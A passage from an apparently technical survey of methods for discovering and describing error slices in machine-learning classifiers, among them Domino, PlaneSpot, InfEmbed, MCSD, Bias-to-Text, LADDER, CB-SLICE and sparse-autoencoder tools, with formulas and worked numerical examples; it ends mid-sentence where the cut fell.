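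Plumb and colleagues found the opposite on their drawn shapes. Domino's discovery rate rose from 64% to 80% when they replaced CLIP with the classifier's own embedding. They suggest that CLIP, which was trained on web pictures, suits photos better than drawings. The way they planted failures probably mattered too. They mislabeled every training picture in a slice, and the resulting classifiers had near-perfect accuracy outside the planted slices and near-zero accuracy inside them. By Sohoni and colleagues' argument, a classifier with such a wide gap must separate the slice almost completely in its own embedding. The classifiers in Eyuboglu and colleagues' tests had milder faults, with at most 30% of the labels in a slice wrong, for example. Most naturally occurring error slices are probably closer to the milder kind.

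### PlaneSpot's two-dimensional map

PlaneSpot, the method from Plumb and colleagues, compresses the embedding much further than Domino does. It takes all the held-out photos of one class and uses scvis to reduce the classifier's own embeddings to a two-dimensional map, with both coordinates scaled from 0 to 1. It adds a third number, the classifier's confidence in the correct class multiplied by a weight *w*. It then fits a Gaussian mixture to the three numbers, choosing the number of clusters with a score that penalises extra ones. It ranks the clusters by error rate times number of errors, so that neither a tiny cluster nor a large one with few mistakes easily comes first. The snow slice, with 30 errors in 100 photos, would score 0.3 × 30 = 9, and a cluster of ten photos that are all wrong would score 10.

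PlaneSpot found 57% of the planted slices with no weight on confidence and 95% with a small weight (*w* = 0.025). Sharp compression also helped, and in separate tests on the drawn shapes the discovery rate was 85% with two dimensions and 53% with sixteen. Reducing to two dimensions with PCA gave 70%, and on real photos PCA was again 15 points behind scvis. A map that preserves neighbourhoods evidently keeps information that PCA loses.

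PlaneSpot still merges separate failures. Plumb and colleagues looked at the photos in the planted slices that each method had missed, and found that between a third (for Spotlight) and 57% (for PlaneSpot) of them were in a returned group that combined several true slices. They then inspected PlaneSpot's maps for ten of the worst cases. In eight, the true slices were easy to tell apart by eye, so the clustering had joined slices that the embedding kept separate. On maps of real photo collections, they also saw small slices that appeared as a few outliers or an odd shape, which a Gaussian fits badly. They therefore suggest showing the map to a person, who could draw the boundaries by hand.

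### Grouping errors by the training data behind them

All the methods so far group photos that some network represents similarly. *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings* (Wang, Adebayo and colleagues, 2023) instead defines a coherent slice as one whose errors are "wrong for the same reason". It measures this with *influence functions*, which estimate how much the loss on a test photo would change if a given training photo were removed and the model retrained. Each test photo has a list of influences, one for every training photo, and the method treats two errors as having the same cause if their lists are similar.

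These lists are as long as the training set, so Wang and colleagues replace them with short *influence embeddings*. The influence of training example *z*′ on test example *z* is

$$I(z',z)=\nabla L(z')^{\mathsf T}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

where ∇*L* is the gradient of the loss, meaning the direction in which the model's internal numbers would have to change to raise the loss fastest, and *H* describes how that gradient itself changes nearby. Their method, InfEmbed, approximates *H*<sup>−1</sup> as *M*λ<sup>−1</sup>*M*<sup>T</sup>, with far fewer columns in *M* than the model has parameters. It then gives every example the embedding μ(*z*) = λ<sup>−1/2</sup>*M*<sup>T</sup>∇*L*(*z*), typically 100 numbers long. Multiplying the embeddings of a training photo and a test photo entry by entry and adding up the results gives the estimated influence of one on the other. Wang and colleagues prove that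 test photos with similar embeddings also have similar lists of influences. InfEmbed can therefore group the photos with K-means, a standard algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest of *K* centres.

InfEmbed has no counterpart to γ, and a simplified case shows why. If only the last layer of the network counts and *H* is left out, the similarity of two examples is

$$\bigl[(y-p)\cdot(y'-p')\bigr]\times\bigl[x\cdot x'\bigr]$$

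where *x* is the penultimate-layer embedding, *y* is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and *p* is the list of predicted probabilities. Suppose the classes are "car" and "truck", and the model gives two cars a 10% chance of being cars. Both have *y* − *p* = (0.9, −0.9), so the first bracket is 1.62. For one such car and a truck that the model is equally sure is a car, it is −1.62. For the same misclassified car and a car that the model recognises with 95% confidence, it is only 0.09. Mistakes of the same type attract each other and opposite mistakes repel each other, with no weight for the user to tune.

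InfEmbed can also search for slices that meet a rule, such as at least 25 photos and at most 40% accuracy, by splitting the data repeatedly until it finds them. Wang and colleagues ran this search on 5,000 test photos from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, using a classifier with 69% accuracy. It returned 25 slices containing 954 photos in total and about 40% of the classifier's errors. One slice combined vine snakes with analogue clocks. The training photos that most harmed the classifier's predictions on this slice all contained a clock hand, which looks like a thin snake. The errors plausibly share a cause, but someone who saw only the slice might well call it incoherent.

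Those harmful training images can point to the cause of a failure, which a slice alone cannot. In another test, Wang and colleagues used a task that estimates a child's age from bone X-rays. They added a mark, such as a tag or a stripe, to all the training X-rays of one age group but to none of the test X-rays. InfEmbed found that the model failed on that age group, and about 80% of the training images that most harmed performance on that slice had the mark. A user still has to look at those images and notice the mark.

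A classifier made 475 errors on a collection of news stories. Nine of InfEmbed's slices together held 452 stories, of which the classifier labeled only 3% correctly. One of these slices held 45 business stories that the classifier had labeled as world news. Wang and colleagues suggest that mentions of countries misled it. The slice isn't enough to confirm this, because it leaves out any business stories about foreign countries that the classifier got right.

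InfEmbed also needs more access than competing methods. It requires the training data and the model's gradients, whereas Domino needs only the model's predictions.

### Slices of any shape

Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, drop the Gaussian cloud. Their method, MCSD, computes CLIP embeddings and links each photo to its ten nearest neighbours. The *manifold compactness* of a slice is the average number of links from a member to other members:

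$$\mathrm{MC}(S)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i,j\in S}q_{ij}$$

Here *q*<sub>*ij*</sub> is 1 if photo *j* is among the ten nearest neighbours of photo *i* and 0 otherwise. A chain of neighbouring photos can score well even if it curves through the space, because the measure does not depend on the distance between the two ends.

MCSD then chooses a weight *w*<sub>*i*</sub> between 0 and 1 for every photo so as to maximise

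$$\sum_i w_i l_i+\lambda\sum_{i,j}w_iw_jq_{ij}\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\sum_i w_i\le\alpha n$$

where *l*<sub>*i*</sub> is the loss on photo *i*, λ sets the importance of compactness, and α is the largest share of the data that the slice may take up. The photos with the highest weights form the slice. At λ = 1, a badly misclassified photo with a loss of 3 and no links to the rest of the slice adds 3 to the total. A barely misclassified photo with a loss of 0.7, two links to other members and two links from them adds 4.7, so MCSD prefers it. To find another slice, the user removes the photos in the first one and runs the method again.

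Yu and colleagues varied λ, the weight on compactness, for a classifier that recognises blond hair in photos of celebrities and was right on 76.4% of the blond people. They measured each slice on photos that MCSD had not searched. Accuracy on the slice was 27.8% with λ = 0, which selects by loss alone, and 18.1% with λ = 0.8, presumably because the photos with the highest losses shared fewer features that carried over to new photos. Higher values of λ made the slices more compact but raised accuracy on them. At λ = 2, accuracy was 33.8% and compactness was 8.09, up from 2.94 at λ = 0.

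The result also depends on the size limit, which Yu and colleagues set from experience at 5% of small datasets and 1% of larger ones. When they let the slice include 30% of the blond photos, accuracy on the slice rose to 67.7%, close to the average. MCSD is also slower than Domino, taking 39 seconds instead of 1.3 on about 3,000 photos.

Yu and colleagues propose manifold compactness as a general measure of coherence when the true slices are unknown. MCSD scores higher than the other methods on this measure, but that is weak evidence because MCSD maximises it. Its higher precision-at-10 is stronger evidence. Compactness also depends on CLIP, so a group that people would recognise at once can score badly if CLIP places its members far apart.

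Because MCSD uses only the loss on each photo, it works for tasks other than classification. Yu and colleagues ran it on an object detector for driving scenes. In the photos they sampled from its slices, the poorly detected pedestrians and traffic lights appeared at night. Domino and PlaneSpot could not be included in that comparison because they need class probabilities.

On the celebrity photos, MCSD, which works without tags, found a slice that no annotated attribute describes. Among people without blond hair, the slice consisted of women in photos with a twentieth-century look, and none of the dataset's 40 attributes covers a vintage style. The classifier was right on 75.7% of these women, compared with 98.2% of all people without blond hair. Among blond people, the sampled members of the slice were all men, which a search over attributes could also have found because the dataset records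 sex.

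## Turning a cluster into a description

People can look through a cluster of photos and write a description, but a model with many classes can have a large number of clusters. Several methods therefore generate descriptions automatically, most of them by using CLIP or a similar joint embedding to match phrases to photos.

### Domino's phrase search

Domino picks its descriptions from a list of phrases prepared in advance. For celebrity photos, Eyuboglu and colleagues used thirty templates with gaps, such as "a photo of a ... woman". They used a language model to fill the gaps in 100,000 ways and kept the 10,000 phrases that were most probable under the model. For ImageNet, they filled a single template, "a photo of ...", with each of the 10,000 most common words in English Wikipedia. CLIP is likely to represent medical data poorly, so for chest X-rays and brain recordings they trained joint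 embeddings on records paired with doctors' reports. They also used the reports as the phrase list, 159,830 for X-rays and 41,258 for brain recordings.

Domino first averages the embeddings of the photos in a slice, weighting each photo by its share in that slice. It then finds the slice's most common class, averages the embeddings of all photos of that class, and subtracts this second average from the first. Finally, it returns the phrase whose text embedding has the largest dot product with the result:

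$$\hat t=\arg\max_{t}\; g(t)\cdot\left(\bar z_{\text{slice}}-\bar z_{\text{class}}\right)$$

Here *g*(*t*) is the embedding of phrase *t*, and the two *z̄* terms are the averages.

Without the subtraction, the best match would often be the name of the class. Suppose an embedding had only two coordinates, measuring how much a picture looks like a car and how much it looks like snow. A slice of snowy cars averages (0.9, 0.3), and all the cars average (0.9, 0.05).

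| Phrase | Embedding | Dot product with the slice average | Dot product after the subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a car" | (1, 0) | 0.90 | 0 |
| "a car in the snow" | (0.7, 0.7) | 0.84 | 0.18 |
| "snow" | (0, 1) | 0.30 | 0.25 |

Suppose a model fails on photos of cars in snow. When candidate phrases are compared with the slice's average embedding, "a car" ranks first because every photo shows one, but the developer already knows that. Subtracting the average embedding of the whole class removes what the slice shares with other car photos, so the top-ranked phrase describes the snow instead.

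A little algebra shows what the remaining vector means. If the slice lies wholly within one class and makes up a share *p* of it, the class average is *p* times the slice average plus (1 − *p*) times the average of the rest of the class. So

$$\bar z_{\text{slice}}-\bar z_{\text{class}}=(1-p)\left(\bar z_{\text{slice}}-\bar z_{\text{rest}}\right)$$

The factor (1 − *p*) is the same for every phrase, so it doesn't change the ranking. Domino therefore returns the phrase that best separates the slice from the rest of its class. The model's errors affect the choice of phrase only by helping to form the slice.

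Eyuboglu and colleagues tested the descriptions on everyday photos and faces with planted failures, where each slice had a known name. They counted a description as right if it contained that name or a synonym from the dictionary WordNet.

| Planted failure | True name ranked first | True name in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Rare group | 34.7% | 57.4% |
| Spurious correlation | 41.0% | 55.4% |
| Wrong labels | 39.0% | 48.7% |

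These rates are far above chance for a list of thousands of phrases, but the first phrase is still wrong more often than right. The top-ten rates are less useful than they look, because a developer who doesn't know the answer can't tell which of the ten phrases is right. Some of the wrong names may also come from the clustering step, since no phrase can accurately describe a slice of unrelated photos.

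For medical data, Eyuboglu and colleagues give examples instead of rates. In three of them, a seizure detector did worse on young patients, and Domino returned reports that mentioned young age. Their sample photo descriptions aren't typical, because they come only from cases where the right name was among the top five.

### Failure directions

Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, describe the errors of a class without clustering them first. For each class, they train a *linear support vector machine*, a simple classifier that looks for the flat boundary that best separates two groups of points. The points are the CLIP embeddings of held-out photos, and the groups are the photos that the tested model got right and those it got wrong. The boundary gives every embedding *x* a score

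$$h(x)=w\cdot x+b$$

which is positive on the "right" side and negative on the "wrong" side. The vector *w* is perpendicular to the boundary, and moving against it leads towards harder photos. Jain and colleagues call it the direction of the failure.

Text lives in the same space, so the same score can rank captions. Jain and colleagues start from a reference caption *r* that fits the whole class, such as "a photo of a person", and a list of more specific captions *c*, such as "a photo of a person with a moustache". They score only what the specific caption adds:

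$$h\!\left(\frac{c-r}{\lVert c-r\rVert}\right)$$

The caption with the most negative score becomes the description of the failure. The subtraction serves the same purpose as Domino's, but on the text instead of the images. As a side effect, dividing by the length makes a caption that barely differs from the reference count as much as one that differs a lot.

They tested this on a classifier that labels celebrities as old or young. Its training photos had four old men for every old woman and four young women for every young man. Old women and young men made up 33% of the data but 89% of the photos that the support vector machines flagged as errors. The top three captions all described women for the "old" class and men for the "young" class. The right answer was easy to reach because the list had only about 300 captions, built from the dataset's own attributes plus the words "man" and "woman".

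Jain and colleagues also tested the accuracy of their captions on CIFAR-100. For each of the 20 broad classes, they removed most of one subclass from the training set, for example the beavers among the aquatic mammals. The caption for that subclass ranked first in 80% of the classes and in the top two in 95%. These figures can't be compared directly with Domino's 35 to 41%, because each choice was among five subclass names, so guessing would rank the right one first 20% of the time.

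One direction per class can describe only one failure. If a model misses both snowy cars and cars photographed from inside, a single boundary has to cover both, and Jain and colleagues leave separating several failures to future work. They also score how well the support vector machine predicts the tested model's errors on photos the support vector machine wasn't trained on. A high score means the errors follow a simple pattern that can be described. In their experiments, this score rose with the strength of the planted correlation.

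### Keywords from captions

A fixed list limits what a method can say about a slice. Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, get their words from the photos instead. Their method, Bias-to-Text, runs a captioning model on the misclassified photos of one class and extracts the keywords that these captions have in common. It then scores each keyword *a* by comparing the photos that the model got wrong with those it got right:

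$$s(a)=g(a)\cdot\bar z_{\text{wrong}}-g(a)\cdot\bar z_{\text{correct}}$$

Bias-to-Text's score equals the dot product of *g*(*a*) with the difference between two averages, one over a class's errors and the other over its correct answers. Domino's formula has the same form but compares a slice with its whole class.

Kim and colleagues tried it on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto photos of land or water. About 95% of the training pictures pair each kind of bird with its usual background. For waterbirds, "bamboo forest" scored 3.61 and "woods" 2.24, while "bird" scored −0.09. Class words score near zero because they fit correctly classified and misclassified photos equally well. The keywords were also more specific than the dataset's own background label, "land".

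The method found some failures that nobody had planted. A classifier tended to mistake ants for bees when the picture included a flower. On household photos from countries with different income levels, the keywords included "fire" for stoves and "hole" for toilet seats, because the classifier did badly on stoves with open fires and on squat toilets.

Kim and colleagues report that a keyword's score correlates at −0.95 with a measure of how well the model does on photos that resemble the keyword. The correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because both numbers come from the same CLIP similarities and the same split into right and wrong answers. Their retraining experiment is better evidence. They used the keywords to sort training photos into groups, then retrained a hair-colour classifier to do well on its worst group. Accuracy on that group rose from 47.7% to 90.4%, compared with 90.0%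 when they used the dataset's own group labels. So for this failure on blond men, the keyword "man" was about as useful as human annotation.

*FACTS* (Yenamandra, Ramesh and colleagues, 2023) borrows this way of naming slices but forms the slices differently. It targets spurious correlations, such as birds that mostly appear on grass. It first trains a model with a heavy penalty on large weights, which keeps the model simple and makes it rely on the easy cue, here the grass. The gap in training accuracy between photos that follow the correlation and photos that break it was 23 points for this model and 0.1 points for an ordinary one. FACTS then fits a mixture model to each class, using the simplified model's outputs and CLIP embeddings, ranks the resulting slices by accuracy, and takes keywords from their captions.

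On a dataset of six kinds of object in six settings, FACTS had a precision-at-10 of 0.62 and Domino 0.27. The two methods tied on Waterbirds and on celebrity photos, which each have only one or two slices to find. These figures don't measure the quality of the names given to the slices. The published names include "birds: water" and "birds: sunset". The dataset's label for the second group was probably "dim lighting", so a test based on exact matches would count "sunset" as a mistake, although a developer would find it useful.

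### Hypotheses written by a language model

A keyword can't express a relation, and it is awkward for something that is missing. The pneumothorax classifier does worse on collapsed lungs *without* a chest drain, but a captioner describes what is in a picture and has no reason to mention an absent drain. Ghosh, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *LADDER*, deal with this by looking at what the model's successes share. For each class, their method takes the following steps:

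1. It converts the tested classifier's own embeddings into the joint image–text space, using a mapping learned for that purpose.
2. It subtracts the average of the misclassified photos from the average of the correct ones. The result points towards features that go with correct answers, the opposite of Bias-to-Text's direction.
3. It retrieves the sentences that best match this difference, 200 for everyday photos and 100 for medical images. The sentences come from automatic captions or from radiology reports.
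4. GPT-4o reads the sentences, without seeing any images, and writes hypotheses about attributes that the classifier depends on. For each one it also writes several sentences that describe the attribute in different contexts.
5. The method averages the embeddings of those sentences and collects the images that match them poorly. If the error rate in this group is at least 10% higher than in the class as a whole, it reports an error slice.

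For pneumothorax, many of the retrieved sentences came from reports that mentioned chest tubes. This led to the hypothesis that the classifier relies on tubes, and the slice was the set of images of collapsed lungs without tubes.

Ghosh and colleagues also built an artificial dataset in which every image of one class had a yellow box to the left of a red box, while the boxes in the other class were placed at random. The language model correctly proposed that the classifier relied on the boxes' positions, which a list of keywords such as "yellow" and "box" would not show. However, the captions included the positions, so the test shows only that the language model can find a pattern already in the text. With photos, too, a feature that the captioner never mentions can't reach the language model through the captions.

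The text can be metadata instead of descriptions of the images. Ghosh and colleagues also gave the language model records such as patients' ages and the technical headers of image files. This produced hypotheses about breast implants, the angle of the X-ray and the way a file encodes brightness, details that ordinary captions may leave out.

LADDER reports 50% better precision-at-10 on medical images than Domino and FACTS. Like the scores for FACTS, this measures whether the right images are grouped together, not whether the sentences describing them are accurate.

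A model can also compare the images directly, as HiBug2 does with pairs of photos when it looks for tags. This doesn't depend on the difference appearing in a caption. But two photos differ in many ways unrelated to the tested model's errors, so HiBug2 still needs its search. Comparing a set of misclassified photos with a set of correctly classified ones would need a similar check, because a difference between two small samples may not hold in the rest of the data.

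The methods differ in where their words come from and in how directly anyone has tested those words:

| Method | Source of the words | Evidence that the words are right |
|---|---|---|
| Domino | fixed list of phrases | true name first in 35–41% of planted failures |
| Failure directions | fixed list of captions | true subclass first in 80% of classes, with five to choose from |
| Bias-to-Text | captions of misclassified photos | retraining with the keywords matched retraining with the dataset's labels |
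| FACTS | captions of the photos in a slice | example names |
| LADDER | captions, reports or records, read by a language model | examples, and precision-at-10 of the resulting slices |

### How descriptions go wrong

A search over a fixed list always returns the phrase with the largest dot product, even when the right phrase isn't on the list, and Domino gives no warning when this happens. Domino's list for ImageNet has only single words after "a photo of", so it can't contain "the inside of a car". Jain and colleagues found a failure on chest X-rays that a list of captions about diseases would have missed. Among patients without fluid around the lungs, the images that their method flagged as hard were dimmer and blurrier than usual. About 60% of them had been taken from front to back, compared with 38% of all the images in that class. Taking the X-ray from back to front gives a clearer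 image, but the patient has to be well enough to stand. The researchers could link the poorer images to the position because the dataset records it.

Jain and colleagues also tried a method that needs no list of phrases. They fed a point between the reference caption and the failure direction into an image generator that takes CLIP embeddings as input. For a classifier of small photos, the generator's "hard" cats were white and on grass, and across classes the classifier did worst on the "hard" images. A person still has to look at the pictures and decide what matters in them.

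A phrase can also name something that accompanies the real cause. When Jain and colleagues ran Domino on their old-or-young classifier, one slice received the captions "a photo of her debut album", "a photo of carole lombard" and "a photo of tina turner". The common factor was that the people were women. The other slice consisted of men, and its captions described them as compelling, satisfied and hungry. Jain and colleagues' own captions were closer to the truth, but they included details such as an oval face. For the "old" class, all three described "a young woman", although the dataset labels everyone in that class as old. The classifier's errors in that class are old people it classified as young, and CLIP probably makes the same mistake on some of them.

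A description that names a class is usually of no use to the developer, but it sometimes reveals a wrong label. Kim and colleagues got the keyword "bee" for some misclassified photos labeled as flies, and the photos turned out to show bees.

Other mistakes come from the captioning model. On photos with simulated frost, Bias-to-Text returned the keyword "window" because the captioning model confused the frost with a pane of glass. It returned "cave" for photos of wardrobes in low-income countries, where the wardrobes often stood in dark places. Someone who took these keywords literally would collect photos of windows and caves. Kim and colleagues compared five captioning models. All five produced the main keywords, such as "man", "forest" and "beach", but only one produced "rainforest" or "lake". They also warn that captioning models trained on web pictures may describe medical and satellite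 images badly.

The choice of scoring model also affects which keywords are kept. For the blond celebrities, four scoring models ranked the keywords in the same order but gave them different scores. Kim and colleagues kept keywords that scored above 1.0. With CLIP, that cutoff keeps "man" (1.06) and drops "player" (0.35) and "face" (−0.28). With BLIP-2, another image–text model, "player" scored 2.67 and "face" 1.46, so the same cutoff would keep both, even though every photo in the dataset shows a face.

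The hardest mistake to notice is a description that fits the slice but also fits many photos that the model handles well. Suppose a method finds 30 misclassified cars among the 2,000 photos from the earlier example, and all 30 are parked. "Parked cars" fits all of them, but if 900 of the 2,000 photos show parked cars and the model gets the other 870 right, its accuracy on parked cars is 96.7%, slightly above its overall accuracy of 95%.

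Domino's formula doesn't guard against this, because the slice has more parked cars than the class as a whole. Bias-to-Text would probably reject the phrase, since only 30 of the model's 100 errors show parked cars, compared with 870 of its 1,900 correct answers. But a keyword with a positive score may still not describe an error slice. If a keyword fits 10 of the 100 errors and 95 of the correct answers, it is twice as common among the errors, yet the model is right on 90.5% of the photos it fits. That performance gap of 4.5 points is far below the 20 points that Johnson and colleagues used as an example threshold.

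## Audits built on concepts

Some audits look for failures in *concepts* that the tested model itself represents, rather than taking captions or keywords from a second model. A concept is a property that a person would recognise, such as "striped" or "water background".

### Correcting a single mistake

A *concept direction* is like the failure directions of Jain and colleagues, except that the boundary separates a network's embeddings of photos that show a concept from those of photos that don't. Moving an embedding in this direction has roughly the effect of adding the concept to the photo. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) describes an early method of this kind, TCAV, which finds the directions of concepts the user chose beforehand and measures how they relate to the model's predictions.

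These directions can also help explain a single mistake. *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) proposes changing the amounts of concepts in a misclassified input until the classifier gives the right answer. The change should involve only a few concepts and be realistic, so it shouldn't add snow to a photo that already shows snow. Suppose a classifier answers "car" when its score is above zero, and a photo of a snowy car scores −0.6. If one step away from "snow" adds 0.8 to the score and one step towards "road" adds 0.1, then moving just over three quarters of a step away from snow corrects the mistake, while moving towards road would take more than six steps.

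*Counterfactual Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) applies the same idea to a list of concept labels and looks for the smallest edit that would change the predicted class. A user can also supply the right class, and the model then proposes corrected concepts. *CoLa-DCE* (2024) shows the change as a picture. In its example, a classifier mistook a brambling for a junco, another small bird. The bird in the corrected picture had an orange chest, a slightly different feather pattern and a grey-blue head. The paper concludes that the original photo was a rare case of its class.

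One misclassified brambling isn't a slice, though. If the classifier recognises most other bramblings without orange chests, the missing orange explains this mistake but predicts few others. An audit has to collect many mistakes and look for what they share.

### How CB-SLICE works

CB-SLICE, the method from Konforti and colleagues, does this for a kind of classifier called a *concept bottleneck model*. In this model, a concept encoder estimates the probability that each concept on a fixed list is present in a photo. A label predictor then chooses the class from these estimates alone. The 116 concepts for the Waterbirds photos are 112 bird attributes and four backgrounds.

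Konforti and colleagues round each concept's probability to 0 or 1 before it reaches the label predictor. Otherwise, the difference between 0.61 and 0.64 might carry information about something other than the concept, such as the background, and the label predictor could learn to use it, a problem known as *leakage*.

Since the label depends only on the concepts, researchers can overwrite one concept, leave the others alone, and see how the answer changes. This is an *intervention*. For each misclassified photo in the held-out data, CB-SLICE gives concept *i* the score

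$$T_i=(1-\hat c_i)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\hat y_{\hat c_i=0}\,\|\,\hat y\bigr)+\hat c_i\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\hat y_{\hat c_i=1}\,\|\,\hat y\bigr)$$

Here *ĉ*<sub>*i*</sub> is the encoder's probability for the concept, and *ŷ* is the list of predicted class probabilities, whose subscripts show whether the concept was set to absent (0) or present (1). *D*<sub>KL</sub> measures how different two lists of probabilities are and is 0 when they are identical. The score is the expected change in the prediction when the concept is set to present with probability *ĉ*<sub>*i*</sub> and to absent otherwise.

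With rounded concepts, one of the two terms is always zero, because setting a concept to the value it already has changes nothing. Suppose the model gives a land bird a 70% chance of being a water bird, and that removing "medium size" cuts this to 20% while removing "black bill" cuts it to 65%.

| Concept | Encoder's probability | Change in the prediction (*D*<sub>KL</sub>) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
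| "medium size" | 0.70 | 0.534 | 0.160 |
| "medium size" | 0.99 | 0.534 | 0.005 |
| "black bill" | 0.70 | 0.006 | 0.002 |

The score favours concepts that strongly affect the label and that the encoder is unsure about. A concept that the encoder confidently gets wrong scores close to zero, so this step may discard some real causes of error. CB-SLICE averages the scores over the misclassified photos of each class and keeps the ten highest-scoring concepts per class. On Waterbirds, keeping only these concepts produced better slices than using all of them.

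Next, CB-SLICE clusters the misclassified photos by the *logits* of the remaining concepts. The logit of a probability *p* is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which spreads out values near 0 and 1, so the logits of 0.99 and 0.999 are 2.3 apart. The clustering uses a Gaussian mixture, as Domino's does, with one extra term that favours clusters whose members share true concepts and another that favours clusters whose members share predicted concepts. Together, the two terms favour groups of photos on which the encoder makes the same mistake, such as small birds that it labels "medium size".

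Finally, CB-SLICE picks keywords for each slice *S*<sub>*j*</sub> using a second intervention score:

$$\mathrm{ECSA}_i(x)=\mathbb E_{v\sim \mathrm{Bern}(\hat c_i)}\Bigl[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(P(S_j\mid x,\hat c_i=v)\,\|\,P(S_j\mid x)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

*P*(*S*<sub>*j*</sub> | *x*) is the probability that photo *x* belongs to the slice, and *v* is 1 with probability *ĉ*<sub>*i*</sub> and 0 otherwise. The score is the expected change in the photo's slice membership when someone overwrites the concept. The concepts with the highest average scores over the slice become its keywords, marked as present or absent. Comparing these keywords with the true concept labels shows which concepts the encoder got wrong.

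This second score measures what the inputs in the slice have in common, rather than what changes the class label. A keyword is linked to the mistake only because it passed the earlier filter.

### What CB-SLICE found

On Waterbirds, one slice consisted of land birds that the model had classified as water birds. They were pictured against a lake, and the encoder had wrongly predicted "medium size" for them. About 94% of the medium-sized birds in the dataset are water birds, as are practically all of those pictured over a lake, so the combination pushes the model strongly towards the wrong answer.

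Researchers usually call this failure "land birds on water". However, the two concept bottleneck models that Konforti and colleagues trained classified 80.6% and 81.9% of land birds on water correctly, and an ordinary network classified 83.2% correctly. Each model got at least four of these images right for every one it got wrong, so the failing region must be narrower than the whole group. Land birds on water are still an error slice, because accuracy on land birds over land was above 99%. By these percentages, about 30 of one model's roughly 38 errors on land birds were over water.

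The explanation in terms of size is also uncertain. Most water birds in the training photos appear over water, so about nine in ten medium-sized birds probably do too, compared with about a quarter of all birds. An encoder trained on these photos could learn to treat water as evidence of medium size, and the background would then be causing the mistake that the explanation attributes to size. One could test this by pasting the same bird onto different backgrounds and checking whether the predicted size changes, but Konforti and colleagues report no such test.

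Konforti and colleagues' comparison with other methods' captions is more convincing. The task was to distinguish men from women in CelebA's celebrity photos, and one slice consisted of women whom the classifier had labeled as men. Bias-to-Text gave "native" as the reason for the errors, and Domino gave "man". A developer could not tell from either caption what to fix. CLIP may have mistaken these women for men too. Konforti and colleagues had also given Domino a male and a female version of every phrase, so it could choose a description of men for a slice of women. They warn that acting on such captions could reinforce existing inequalities.

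CB-SLICE can also separate failures of the encoder from failures of the label predictor. Konforti and colleagues trained models to add two handwritten digits from 0 to 3, with only 25 training examples of the pair (2, 2), compared with 250 for most other pairs. The models got none of the (2, 2) pairs right. The keywords showed that the encoder had recognised both digits, so the fault was in the label predictor, which had too few examples of the combination to learn from. In another slice, the encoder mistook a 3 on the right for a 2, and the model answered 5 instead of 6. More varied examples of handwritten 3s would be a sensible remedy there.

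A cluster of similar mistakes is not necessarily an error slice, however. Another group consisted of pairs (0, 2) that the model added up to 0. Both concept bottleneck models got 97.2% of these pairs right, making only seven errors each on the 250 validation examples. CB-SLICE cannot filter out such groups because it clusters only the errors. It scored higher than competing methods on most benchmarks, but these scores measure whether it groups the right photos. The evidence for its keywords consists of examples.

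### Concepts from sparse autoencoders

A concept bottleneck model needs a list of concepts in advance. A *sparse autoencoder* produces candidates without one. It is a small network that takes an embedding *x* from inside the tested model, converts it into a much longer list *z* in which almost every entry is zero, and rebuilds the embedding from that list:

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{dec}})+b_{\text{enc}}\bigr),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

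ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training makes *x̂* as close to *x* as possible while allowing only a few nonzero entries in *z*. Each column of *W*<sub>dec</sub> is a direction in the embedding space, called a *feature*, and the matching entry of *z* is its strength in this input. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to one concept, because the autoencoder has to rebuild every embedding from only a few features.

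Features don't come with names, so a person or a language model has to look at the inputs that activate each one and write a label. In *What Makes Good Multilingual Reasoning?* (2026), GPT-4o receives the ten passages that activate a feature most strongly and ten random passages that don't activate it, and describes the difference.

Kerrigan and colleagues built SAEfarer, a tool that uses such features to find errors in text classifiers. Their example classifier sorts news stories into four topics. Each of its embeddings has 768 numbers, and the autoencoder has 6,144 features, of which eight are active on each *token* (a word or part of a word). A story belongs to a feature's slice if at least one of its tokens activates the feature. SAEfarer can rank the features by the classifier's error rate on these slices or by a specific confusion, such as science stories labelled as business.

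Five PhD students in related fields tried SAEfarer and found the rankings helpful. But for some features with high error rates, the classifier's confusion looked reasonable, and the short snippets didn't show whether the classifier or the given label was wrong. Some features had no clear meaning. A snippet copied into the tool's test box didn't always activate the feature as it had before, because activation also depends on the surrounding text.

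Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, scored language models concept by concept. For concept *c* on benchmark *b*, the score is

$$\chi^{(b,c)}_{\text{model}}=\frac{\sum_i m_b(i)\,\tilde s_{c,i}}{\sum_i \tilde s_{c,i}}$$

where *m*<sub>*b*</sub>(*i*) is the model's mark on question *i*, from 0 to 1, and *s̃*<sub>*c*,*i*</sub> is the average activation of the concept over the question's tokens. The formula is a weighted average of the marks, with more weight on questions that activate the concept strongly. Suppose a concept has activations of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 on three questions, and the model gets only the first one wrong. Its ordinary accuracy is 67%, but its score on the concept is 0.2. Averaging over benchmarks gives an overall score.

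The researchers applied this method to five open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. For Llama 3.1 8B, the main example, they used ten benchmarks of facts, mathematics, reasoning and social bias. The model did well on concepts related to programming and offering help. Its weakest concepts included date formats, checking for palindromes, the addition operator and politely rejecting inappropriate requests. When they repeated the analysis 100 times, each time leaving out a random fifth of the questions, the scores had a standard deviation of only 0.014.

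Stable scores can still mislead because, as Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge, the questions that activate a concept may be the hardest ones. The low score for rejecting requests shows that the model did badly on questions that activated this feature. Those questions came from benchmarks of other skills, so the score doesn't show that the model is bad at refusing.

Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, adapted the technique to image generators, which have no single right answer to compare with. They took 10,000 captioned images from the web and had four generators produce new images from the same captions. They then compared how strongly each of 32,000 concepts appeared in the two sets:

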